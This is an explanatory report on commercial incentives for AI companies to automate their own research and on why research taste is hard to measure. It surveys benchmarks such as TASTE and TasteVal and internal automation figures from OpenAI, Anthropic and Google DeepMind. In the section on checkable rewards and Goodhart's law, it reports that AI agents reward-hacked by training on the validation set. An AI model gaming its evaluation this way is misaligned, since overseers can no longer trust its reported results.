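# Commercial incentives for automating AI research and the problem of evaluating research taste

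## What is research taste, and why is it hard to evaluate?

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and what to conclude from their results, when no rule gives the answer. Scientists have long used the word "taste" for a quality they notice in one another. It now matters in practice because the companies that build large AI models delegate much of their coding and experiment-running to AI agents, while people still make most of the decisions about what to pursue. These agents are programs that run on a language model and can operate a computer for hours with little supervision. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its own researchers use agents, reports that the company's staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

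Nobody can determine whether an AI system has research taste without a way to tell good research choices from bad ones. A piece of code passes or fails its tests, often within seconds, but a decision to spend a month of computing time on one idea and drop nine others is harder to evaluate. It may turn out well through judgement or luck, and the nine dropped ideas leave no results to compare it with.

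### From decision to write-up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks across six phases. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is modeled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers is too coarse to show which parts of the job a machine could take over.

| Phase | What it covers | Mostly taste or implementation? |
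|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and computing power | Taste |
| Design | Research ideas, experiment plans, engineering specifications | Taste |
| Build | Code and datasets | Implementation |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Implementation |
| Analyze | Experiments, the behaviour of models, work from outside the company | Taste |
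| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Some of each |

Epoch AI did not sort the phases by the kind of ability they need, but most phases rely mainly on one kind. Build and Run are largely implementation, which means writing code, debugging and running experiments once somebody has decided what to do. But Run can also require taste, as when an engineer sees an odd jump in a training curve and must decide whether it is a bug or a finding. Epoch AI divided tasks more finely where they seemed to involve taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI could do them.

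Exercising research taste takes up little of a researcher's day. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and found that high-level planning took relatively little time but mattered greatly to whether a project produced anything, while coding and debugging took most of the time. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation. Two years later, OpenAI classified the output of its coding agents by Epoch AI's phases. Use had grown in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Planning would be a small share even if agents did a good deal of it, because a plan takes a paragraph and the code to carry it out may take thousands of lines.

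### Ten changes and one large run

Suppose a team wants to make training its next language model cheaper and has ten candidate changes. It has the budget to test all ten on small models, but only one or two near full size. Choosing to spend the year on cheaper training rather than better data or a safer model takes strategic taste, the part of research taste that picks problems. Experimental taste is the part that designs experiments on a given problem and interprets their results. The team needs it to decide which changes should get a large test, what to compare them with, and whether a 30% gain on a small model will carry over to a large one. Writing the code for the ten changes and keeping the runs going is implementation. *TastyBench*, an early test of taste in language models, compares strategic taste to picking a mountain and experimental taste to choosing how to climb it.

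Choosing well reduces the number of large runs a team needs. If exactly one of the ten changes holds up at full size, a team that tests them in random order needs 5.5 large runs on average to find it, while a researcher who reliably ranks it in the top two needs at most two.

In a real case close to this one, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Earlier papers had reported that rivals of AdamW sped up training by 1.4 to 2 times. When Wen and colleagues tuned every method with equal care, no rival's speedup over AdamW exceeded 1.4 times. The best methods' speedup shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, which is still small for a commercial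 model. The earlier figures were too high partly because AdamW had been poorly tuned. In one widely copied recipe, correcting a single AdamW setting sped up training by as much as two times. A researcher with good experimental taste would have suspected a problem with the AdamW baseline before believing the reported speedups.

Careful comparisons also disagreed about which optimizer was best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked MARS and AdEMAMix well ahead of other methods on a model with 720 million parameters, whereas Wen and colleagues had ranked another method, Muon, above MARS. Wen and colleagues attributed the disagreement largely to batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments) and differences in tuning. A team choosing an optimizer in 2025 could have justified following either ranking.

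### Why taste is hard to score

A task is verifiable if someone can score the result quickly, cheaply and reliably, and hard to verify if judging the result is slow, expensive, or dependent on experts who may disagree. Verifiability is a matter of degree, since code that passes its tests may still be very hard to maintain. Choices about research are much closer to the hard-to-verify end, for several reasons.

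Research taste is hard to evaluate partly because results come slowly. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, to test whether research ideas that looked good on paper turned out well. Each idea took 103 hours of work on average, within a three-month window, even though the team had deliberately kept the ideas small. Collecting a thousand such results to train a model on would take about fifty person-years of work. Experiments also require computing power, which adds to the cost. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial runs cost more than the final training run in the development of today's models.

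The results are also noisy, because training starts from random numbers and running the same experiment twice gives two different scores. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this variation in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. They calculated that a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average score would still have at least a third as much error as one who guessed that each new score would equal the last. A single good result is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

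Researchers save money by experimenting on small models, but their findings may not hold for larger ones. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, examined the use of small models to choose training data. They found that minor changes to hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training, could change which data looked better. Lowering the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment, made the small runs a much better guide across 23 mixtures of data. Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about small models generally, and blame past failures on inadequate tuning. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each model size, they could see no regular relation between size and performance; with 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. They still advise caution about extrapolating, and think that research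 on data probably needs other methods. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that only further experiments at larger scale, which researchers were trying to avoid paying for, can show whether a small-scale result holds at that scale.

Experts often disagree about which research is good, which limits the use of their judgments for evaluating research taste. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which sent 882 submissions to two independent committees in 2021. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 papers were accepted by both (Huang, 2026, *The Review Lottery*). The committees differed on 23% of all submissions, compared with about 35% if they had accepted the same numbers at random, so they agreed more than chance would predict, but not by a great deal. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023),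 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, concluded that roughly half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. The same experiment in 2014 found 25.9% disagreement. Huang estimates 20–25% for ICLR, a similar conference, between 2017 and 2025, using a method that tended to underestimate disagreement when checked against the 2021 figures.

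Those reviewers were judging finished papers with results, and proposals are harder to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of several proposals was better. At first, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others came from misreading the proposal. Discussion helped, but more agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate judgments. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), a reanalysis of the 2014 experiment, points out that two conference committees can be perfectly consistent and still arbitrary.

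Research taste is also hard to evaluate because teams rarely run the experiments they reject. A team that picks one change out of ten learns only how that one performed, so it cannot know whether it chose well. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by testing the rejected ideas too. Six AI models read recent papers, proposed five small experiments at a time, ranked them and predicted the outcomes. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked. This was feasible only because each experiment had to fit into 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Even then, whether an experiment succeeded depended partly on how its proposal defined success. Four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and all the reviewers thought that all four results supported it. The three that required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, but the fourth required 8 and failed.

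### Four yardsticks

Nobody can score taste directly, so evaluators measure a proxy, something that stands in for it. Four proxies are in use, and each misses different aspects of taste.

The most direct way to evaluate research taste is to show a model two proposals and check whether it prefers the one that experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues use this method, which can cover questions that no experiment would answer soon, such as how to reduce the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet. But it doesn't test whether the experts are right. Si and colleagues had reviewers score the same ideas as proposals and again as finished short papers. As proposals, ideas from an AI system (based on a 2024 model) beat human ideas by 5.4 to 4.6 out of 10 overall. After researchers had carried them out, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0, a reversal too small to confirm with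 43 projects. The AI system's weak result is dated by now. The more lasting finding is that scores before and after were, in most cases, only weakly related. The later scores were still opinions, but the reviewers who gave them had seen the results.

The publication and citation record offers far more data at almost no cost. *TastyBench* tests whether a model, given descriptions of papers' ideas, can rank the papers by citation velocity, the number of new citations each gathers per month. But famous authors and large computing budgets also attract citations, and the record contains only work that succeeded well enough to be published. A model could learn from it what researchers admire without any examples of promising ideas that failed. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate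 and so aren't available to anyone deciding whether to start a project. They instead use the standing of the journal that accepted the work, which at least records a decision by editors and reviewers. Two NeurIPS committees could not reproduce each other's decisions of this kind, but Gong and colleagues argue that a field's many noisy decisions add up to a usable signal.

A third approach is to ask for predictions and check them against results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had scored better on a set of standard tests. These questions have right answers, but people find them hard. On 45 pairs, the majority vote of five specialists was correct 48.9% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*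 (2026) applies the same idea to public leaderboards. But predicting results is only part of taste. An experiment whose outcome everyone can foresee is a poor use of money, and forecasting that outcome correctly doesn't show that a model can recognize the experiment isn't worth running. The pairs also come mainly from published papers, which leaves out most of the failures, and someone else has already decided that the two methods were worth comparing.

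The last yardstick is compute saved, where compute means computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn give a model and a human expert the same research problem and the same budget of experimental compute, the computing power spent on trial runs. They then find the compute that each needed to reach a score *s* that both attained:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

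If the expert needed 40 hours on the processor and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Of the four measures, this one comes closest to what a company would pay for, because it expresses good choices in the same unit as hardware. It also counts the consequences of a whole series of decisions. However, it requires a problem that has already been chosen and has a fast, clean score, so it doesn't measure strategic taste at all. In the example of the ten training changes, the compute multiplier would show who found the best change soonest, but not whether the team should have been working on cheaper training in the first place.

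### Keeping judgement apart from coding

Many tests of AI research ability give an agent a task and score the final result, so the score combines the quality of the agent's ideas with its skill at implementing them. An agent with poor ideas and flawless code may score as well as one with good ideas and code that crashes, and scores may rise from one year to the next only because models debug better. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone estimating how much of research AI could take over, because implementation has been improving faster than the other parts of research.

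Jaffe and Sherburn therefore separate designing experiments from implementing them. The model under test acts as a Researcher, who describes experiments in general terms and reads reports of the results, while the same Coder agent implements everything for every Researcher, human or machine. Kanke gave all proposals to the same two executors, so that a small model's poor programming would not count against its ideas. But a Researcher who never sees the code has only a partial view of the experiment, and some of Owen's interviewees thought that researchers need close familiarity with the details of implementation. This kind of test may therefore underrate judgement that comes from working with the code.

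### Checkable rewards and Goodhart's law

Much of the recent progress of AI in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning from checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times. A program checks each attempt, by running the code against tests, say, or comparing the final answer with a known one, and returns a reward *r* of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then shifts the model's parameters θ so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less so. Formally, it raises the average reward

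$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where *x* is a problem and *y* an attempt drawn from the model's current behaviour π<sub>θ</sub>. No human has to show the model how to solve anything. The method does need a very large number of verdicts, and it needs them to be right, because whatever the checker accepts is what the model learns to produce.

That last condition matters because of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government bases policy on them. The law is now usually stated more broadly, as saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Citations are a fair sign of a useful paper as long as authors are trying to write useful papers. A model trained to maximize citations may settle on fashionable topics and catchy names, which raise the count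 without improving the science. AI agents also exploit such gaps more literally, which is known as reward hacking. When Jaffe and Sherburn audited their runs, the most common violation was training on the validation set, the examples reserved for checking progress. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the strongest current models, on tasks that the two researchers had designed to be hard to cheat on.

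Together, the method and the law imply that implementation will be automated before taste. Checking a debugging task costs almost nothing and closely tracks the real goal, so a company can run the check millions of times and the model mostly gets better at debugging. Judging a choice among ten training changes requires a large training run for each verdict, and the result is noisy. Cheap proxies, such as reviewers' opinions or citations, can supply more verdicts, but the harder a model is trained on a proxy, the less accurately the proxy measures what it was meant to. Companies can therefore train implementation directly, while taste has to improve mainly as a by-product or through proxies that may become unreliable under heavy training. The same asymmetry distorts forecasts. Epoch AI warns of "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, and in AI research that has mostly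 been implementation.

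## Why do AI companies want to automate their own research, and how far have they got?

AI companies employ a few thousand people with scarce skills and buy enormous amounts of computing power for them to use, so agents can be worth their cost long before they have research taste. Agents take over implementation first, and each stage they take over gives the company a stronger reason to automate the next.

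### What a company stands to gain

The simplest gain is cheaper expert labour. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and one guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of AI researchers' salaries. A company can also start a thousand agents in an afternoon, whereas hiring one good researcher may take months. OpenAI asked its researchers, in two separate questions, how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. Because the trades were hypothetical, the answers are better evidence of the researchers' enthusiasm than of the agents' market value.

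Automating part of a job makes the rest a bottleneck. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, nine for implementation and one for deciding what to try and what the results mean. Agents that work ten times faster cut the nine weeks to 0.9. The project now takes 1.9 weeks, and decisions take up more than half of it. The total cannot fall below one week, however fast the agents become, unless the decisions also get faster.

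Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, argue that the law pushes companies to hand over one stage of research after another to AI. They cite Anthropic, which reported that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. A company in that position will want to automate judgement next, even if it cannot reliably check whether the automated judgement is sound.

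Using computing power better could be worth more than saving on salaries. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff costs, including stock grants, made up 29–49% of the cost of developing four large models, among them GPT-4. In 2025 it estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. These outside estimates are old by the industry's standards. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still lists the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and running agents as one of the biggest unknowns.

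The savings from automation depend on how a company divides its spending between researchers and experiments. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $5 billion on experiments. Replacing every researcher with agents could save at most $1 billion. If the agents also chose experiments well enough to get the same results from half the computing power, a compute multiplier of 2, the company could save $2.5 billion on experiments, or keep spending $5 billion and get results that would previously have cost $10 billion. Agents with poor taste might instead use the same chips to run a larger number of less useful experiments. Agents also need chips to run on, so they compete with experiments for computing power. OpenAI notes that computing power may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

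A lead in research tools may also compound, because a company with better agents can build its next model sooner, and that model supplies even better agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself".

How fast such a lead would grow depends on how much each model helps to build the next. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating, without more people or chips, if each one-point gain on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual increase since coding agents arrived is 9% per point, though it has been rising. Below the threshold, a better model still speeds up work on its successor, but the effect fades unless the company keeps adding researchers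 or computing power. A leading company can therefore benefit today from using its models to build better ones, but a rival with more chips can still overtake it.

OpenAI also gives safety as a reason, since an automated AI researcher could work on making AI systems safe. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. But Pachocki also hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily.

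### Why the best models may stay inside

A company that sells access to its best research agent uses up chips that could have run its own experiments, and it helps its competitors do research. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture or what governments did. Interviewees raised loss of competitive advantage in 12 of the 25 interviews and limited computing power in 10.

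In ten interviews, people also raised the need for money, which favours releasing models. A start-up founder pointed out that the leading companies have to raise about another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see revenue grow. Another interviewee described a compromise in which a company trains a very strong model, never releases it, and uses it to teach the cheaper models that customers get.

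In 2026, companies released some models and kept others internal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the day it published its latest figures on internal automation. Anthropic staff were using three models that the company had finished training between July and October but had not yet released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The article describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Keeping a model internal for even a few months may give a company an advantage, because it can use that time to build the next one.

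### What researchers expected in 2025

Seventeen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described much the same path to automated research. AI would first help people write code, then handle whole parts of a project under direction, and finally run complete research cycles. These researchers disagreed about how hard the last step would be.

Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A doctoral student said this might be difficult because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. A professor disagreed, describing much of AI research as an enormous search through possible settings that a machine with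 enough computing power could carry out. The professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen progress first-hand, but sceptics noted that their employers had investors to impress. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited some of the 25 participants through personal connections, so the numbers are a poor guide to opinion among AI researchers. The disagreement between the student and the professor is more informative because it depends on whether choosing research directions is a distinct skill or a search that more computing power can replace.

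### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The intern mainly needs implementation skill and some experimental taste, but a system that sets its own questions would also need strategic taste.

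OpenAI's use of agents grew quickly even between its September report and its November update:

| Measure | September report | November update |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily spending on agents | more than $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily spending at the 90th percentile | more than $7,000 | $23,000 |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent gets done. The dollar figures are based on OpenAI's customer prices, which may differ a good deal from its own costs.

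Agents also completed more of their tasks on their own between March and October. The share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The September report had also counted successes with human help, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had required at least one human intervention. An intern that often needs help with a day's work will presumably need more with work that takes several days. OpenAI's definition allows for this, because the intern works under human direction.

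These success rates are estimates. In the September report, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, but only where it found evidence of what had happened. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the rates can rise because people have learned what agents are good at.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. By phase of research, they did better at analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These results do not show a simple divide between taste and implementation. Agents' success at analysis is also weak evidence of taste, because a lot of analysis is routine and researchers may keep the parts that need judgement for themselves.

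A more direct way to look for taste is to ask who had the important ideas. OpenAI asked the researchers behind its recent models, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

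People may overrate their own part in a shared idea, and the sample of ideas was small. Still, the answers are consistent with OpenAI's finding that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Some researchers also complained that agents lacked research taste and produced low-quality work that needed close review. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

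### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the start-ups

Anthropic grades the automation of its work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to its September 2026 report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Pistillo and colleagues draw on, more than 90% of the work had reached at least the "AI collaborates" level. At that level, agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. Claude "led" 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time.

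Pistillo and colleagues treat the 26% as a sign that Anthropic is increasingly handing high-level decisions to AI. The figure doesn't establish that, because an agent can lead work that somebody else chose. Their report acknowledges that people still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. It also describes an Anthropic project that delegated experimental taste to agents, which designed every experiment, and left strategic taste to people, whose only meaningful role was setting the direction.

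Google DeepMind reported more modest results in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good result to more computing power and organizational investment.

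Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown since the data for the October report, or the two statements may refer to different kinds of contribution. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it rests on a measured trend.

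Start-ups are trying to build businesses on automated research too. In 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, introduced The AI Scientist, which could take an idea through experiments to a written paper for about $15. In 2025 one of three papers from its successor scored well enough for acceptance at an ICLR workshop. Autoscience, an American start-up, announced the same year that reviewers for ICLR workshops had accepted papers by its system, Carl. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and even there reviewers disagree about a large share of papers. These results show that AI can produce a plausible paper cheaply, but not that the research question was worth spending money on.

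### Activity and progress

Most of the companies' figures, such as running time, spending, lines of code and numbers of experiments, measure how much work people and agents do rather than progress, meaning faster improvement in the models themselves. The 26% figure for work led by Claude shows who does the work, but not how valuable it is. Success rates come closer to measuring progress because they count finished tasks, but a team can finish many tasks that contribute nothing to the next model.

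In July 2026 METR (2026) estimated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become, starting from an eightfold increase in the code they produced. METR used a standard formula from economics:

$$U=\left[\beta\,g^{\,\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *U* is the factor by which a researcher's output increases, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. If it cannot substitute at all (σ = 0), the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding, and the formula simplifies to *U* = *g*<sup>β</sup>. In that case, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive if coding used to take half their time, but only 1.7 times if it took a quarter. Both results assume that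 the additional code is as useful as the old code.

A company whose researchers are 2.8 times as productive will not usually progress 2.8 times as fast, since experiments still take time and chips. Estimates of the gap vary widely. In spring 2026, Anthropic had observed a productivity gain of about fourfold and estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that a fortyfold gain would much more than double progress, and guessed that about fivefold would be enough.

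The best available evidence on progress itself comes from METR's later investigation, in which its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

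If those numbers are accurate, AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally.

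Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster.

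The rate of progress that OpenAI measures in AI models has changed much less than its use of agents. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the comparison in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two rates cover different periods, and work that agents did in October may improve only later models. Even so, agents' running time per researcher had grown elevenfold since May.

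Like other evaluations of AI research, capability indexes are limited because they consist of tasks that are easy to check. METR warned that its result might therefore overstate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. A company could also double its speed on such an index by implementing human ideas faster, even if its agents' taste did not improve. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

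## Can AI models tell a promising research proposal from a weak one?

People may still supply most of the important ideas because agents lack judgement, or because companies have not relied on agents for it. Several research groups have tested judgement more directly by having general-purpose models compare research proposals or write their own. The models did poorly on most of these tests. How much that matters depends on what each test counted as the right answer. This was usually other researchers' opinions or behaviour, and only occasionally the result of an experiment.

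### TASTE and its 92 pairs

For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety. One question described defences against malicious prompts that did well in tests and then failed in use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). For each question, four of them scored the three proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores.

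Most of these judgements were too inconsistent to serve as an answer key. Discussion did not improve agreement with researchers outside the discussion overall, which was 53% before it and 49% after. But among judgements made with "strong" confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Because one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs, they also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total.

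The human score of 77% estimates how often other researchers agreed with the researcher whose preference set the answer. For each proposal, the team drew a score from one of the researchers who had rated it without discussing it with the one who set the answer, then checked which proposal scored higher. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals. Both figures describe unusually clear cases, since for every pair, a researcher was sure of a large difference between the proposals.

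Of the nineteen models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, at 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of agents, scored 51% and 48%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of nineteen random guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's 60% therefore doesn't show by itself that it can judge proposals. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which is harder to attribute to luck, but that score fell to 61% when the questions were hidden.

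Fable 5 scored only 31% on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more closely, even though they were told to judge the research itself. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

Models also weighed the proposals' qualities differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgments of importance, but those judgments correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no positive influence on their overall preferences. At least some of the models'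 errors therefore came from giving the wrong weight to information they had.

### Ten minutes per proposal

The researchers and the models both had little time to think. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading fifteen proposals and an hour discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Their 77% therefore partly reflects the benefit of discussion, and a lone researcher might score lower. The models answered from the text they were given, without searching the literature or discussing the proposals with anyone.

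Increasing the models' reasoning effort did not consistently raise their scores. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60%, but it was the only model that improved in both versions of the test. Literature searches and debate between models might still help.

Hurried human review also has problems. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the selection round for a safety research fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The result partly reflects human taste, because the team had picked the two from 40 candidate proposals. The team attributes the middling rank partly to reviewers' limited time and partly to models' ability to write good proposals.

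TASTE also depends heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher set the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs. Removing the four proposals that appeared most often left 52 pairs. On those pairs, researchers scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%. This gap is half the original one and too small to confirm with so few pairs.

### Is agreement with experts the right standard?

Testing models against expert judgement is practical, partly because some questions have no better standard yet. A model that predicts experts' judgements could also replace some of the feedback researchers now give each other. Even if the experts were often wrong, a company could find such a model useful because it would get judgement of the same quality for less money.

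But this kind of test cannot recognize a model whose judgement is better than the experts'. Suppose the proposal that researchers prefer is actually better in 70% of pairs. A perfect judge would score 70%, while a model that always agreed with the researchers, including when they were wrong, would score 100%. If the researchers' preferences had nothing to do with quality, the perfect judge would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

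Nobody knows how accurate the safety researchers were, but specialists did no better than chance on a related task that has right answers. Wen and colleagues asked panels of five specialists which of two published methods had scored better. Individual specialists sided with their own panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which is only slightly more than chance. Five people flipping coins would side with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. General-purpose models such as o3 predicted the results no better than the specialists, but a model trained specifically on past results did better.

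Experts may also be worse at judging AI-written proposals than human ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, effectiveness scores fell after researchers carried out the ideas, by 1.88 points for AI ideas but only 0.05 for human ones, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Reviewers had apparently overestimated how well the AI ideas would work.

Some disagreements between experts have no right answer. Of 129 disagreements recorded for TASTE, 23% were mainly about factual expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% were mainly about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Experiments could in principle settle the factual disagreements, but disagreements about weighing reflect different priorities. A model can therefore lose points on TASTE just because its priorities differ from those of a small group of safety researchers.

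Many noisy expert votes can show which AI system writes better research ideas on average, but a company deciding whether to fund one project needs a reliable verdict on that project. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-written ideas from 105 computer scientists. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, yet the ranking of the AI systems hardly changed with half the experts removed. The best AI judge matched the experts' overall preferences 72.56% of the time, though that figure uses a different scoring rule from the 56.8%. The AI judges were especially weak at assessing feasibility.

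### Spotting flawed designs

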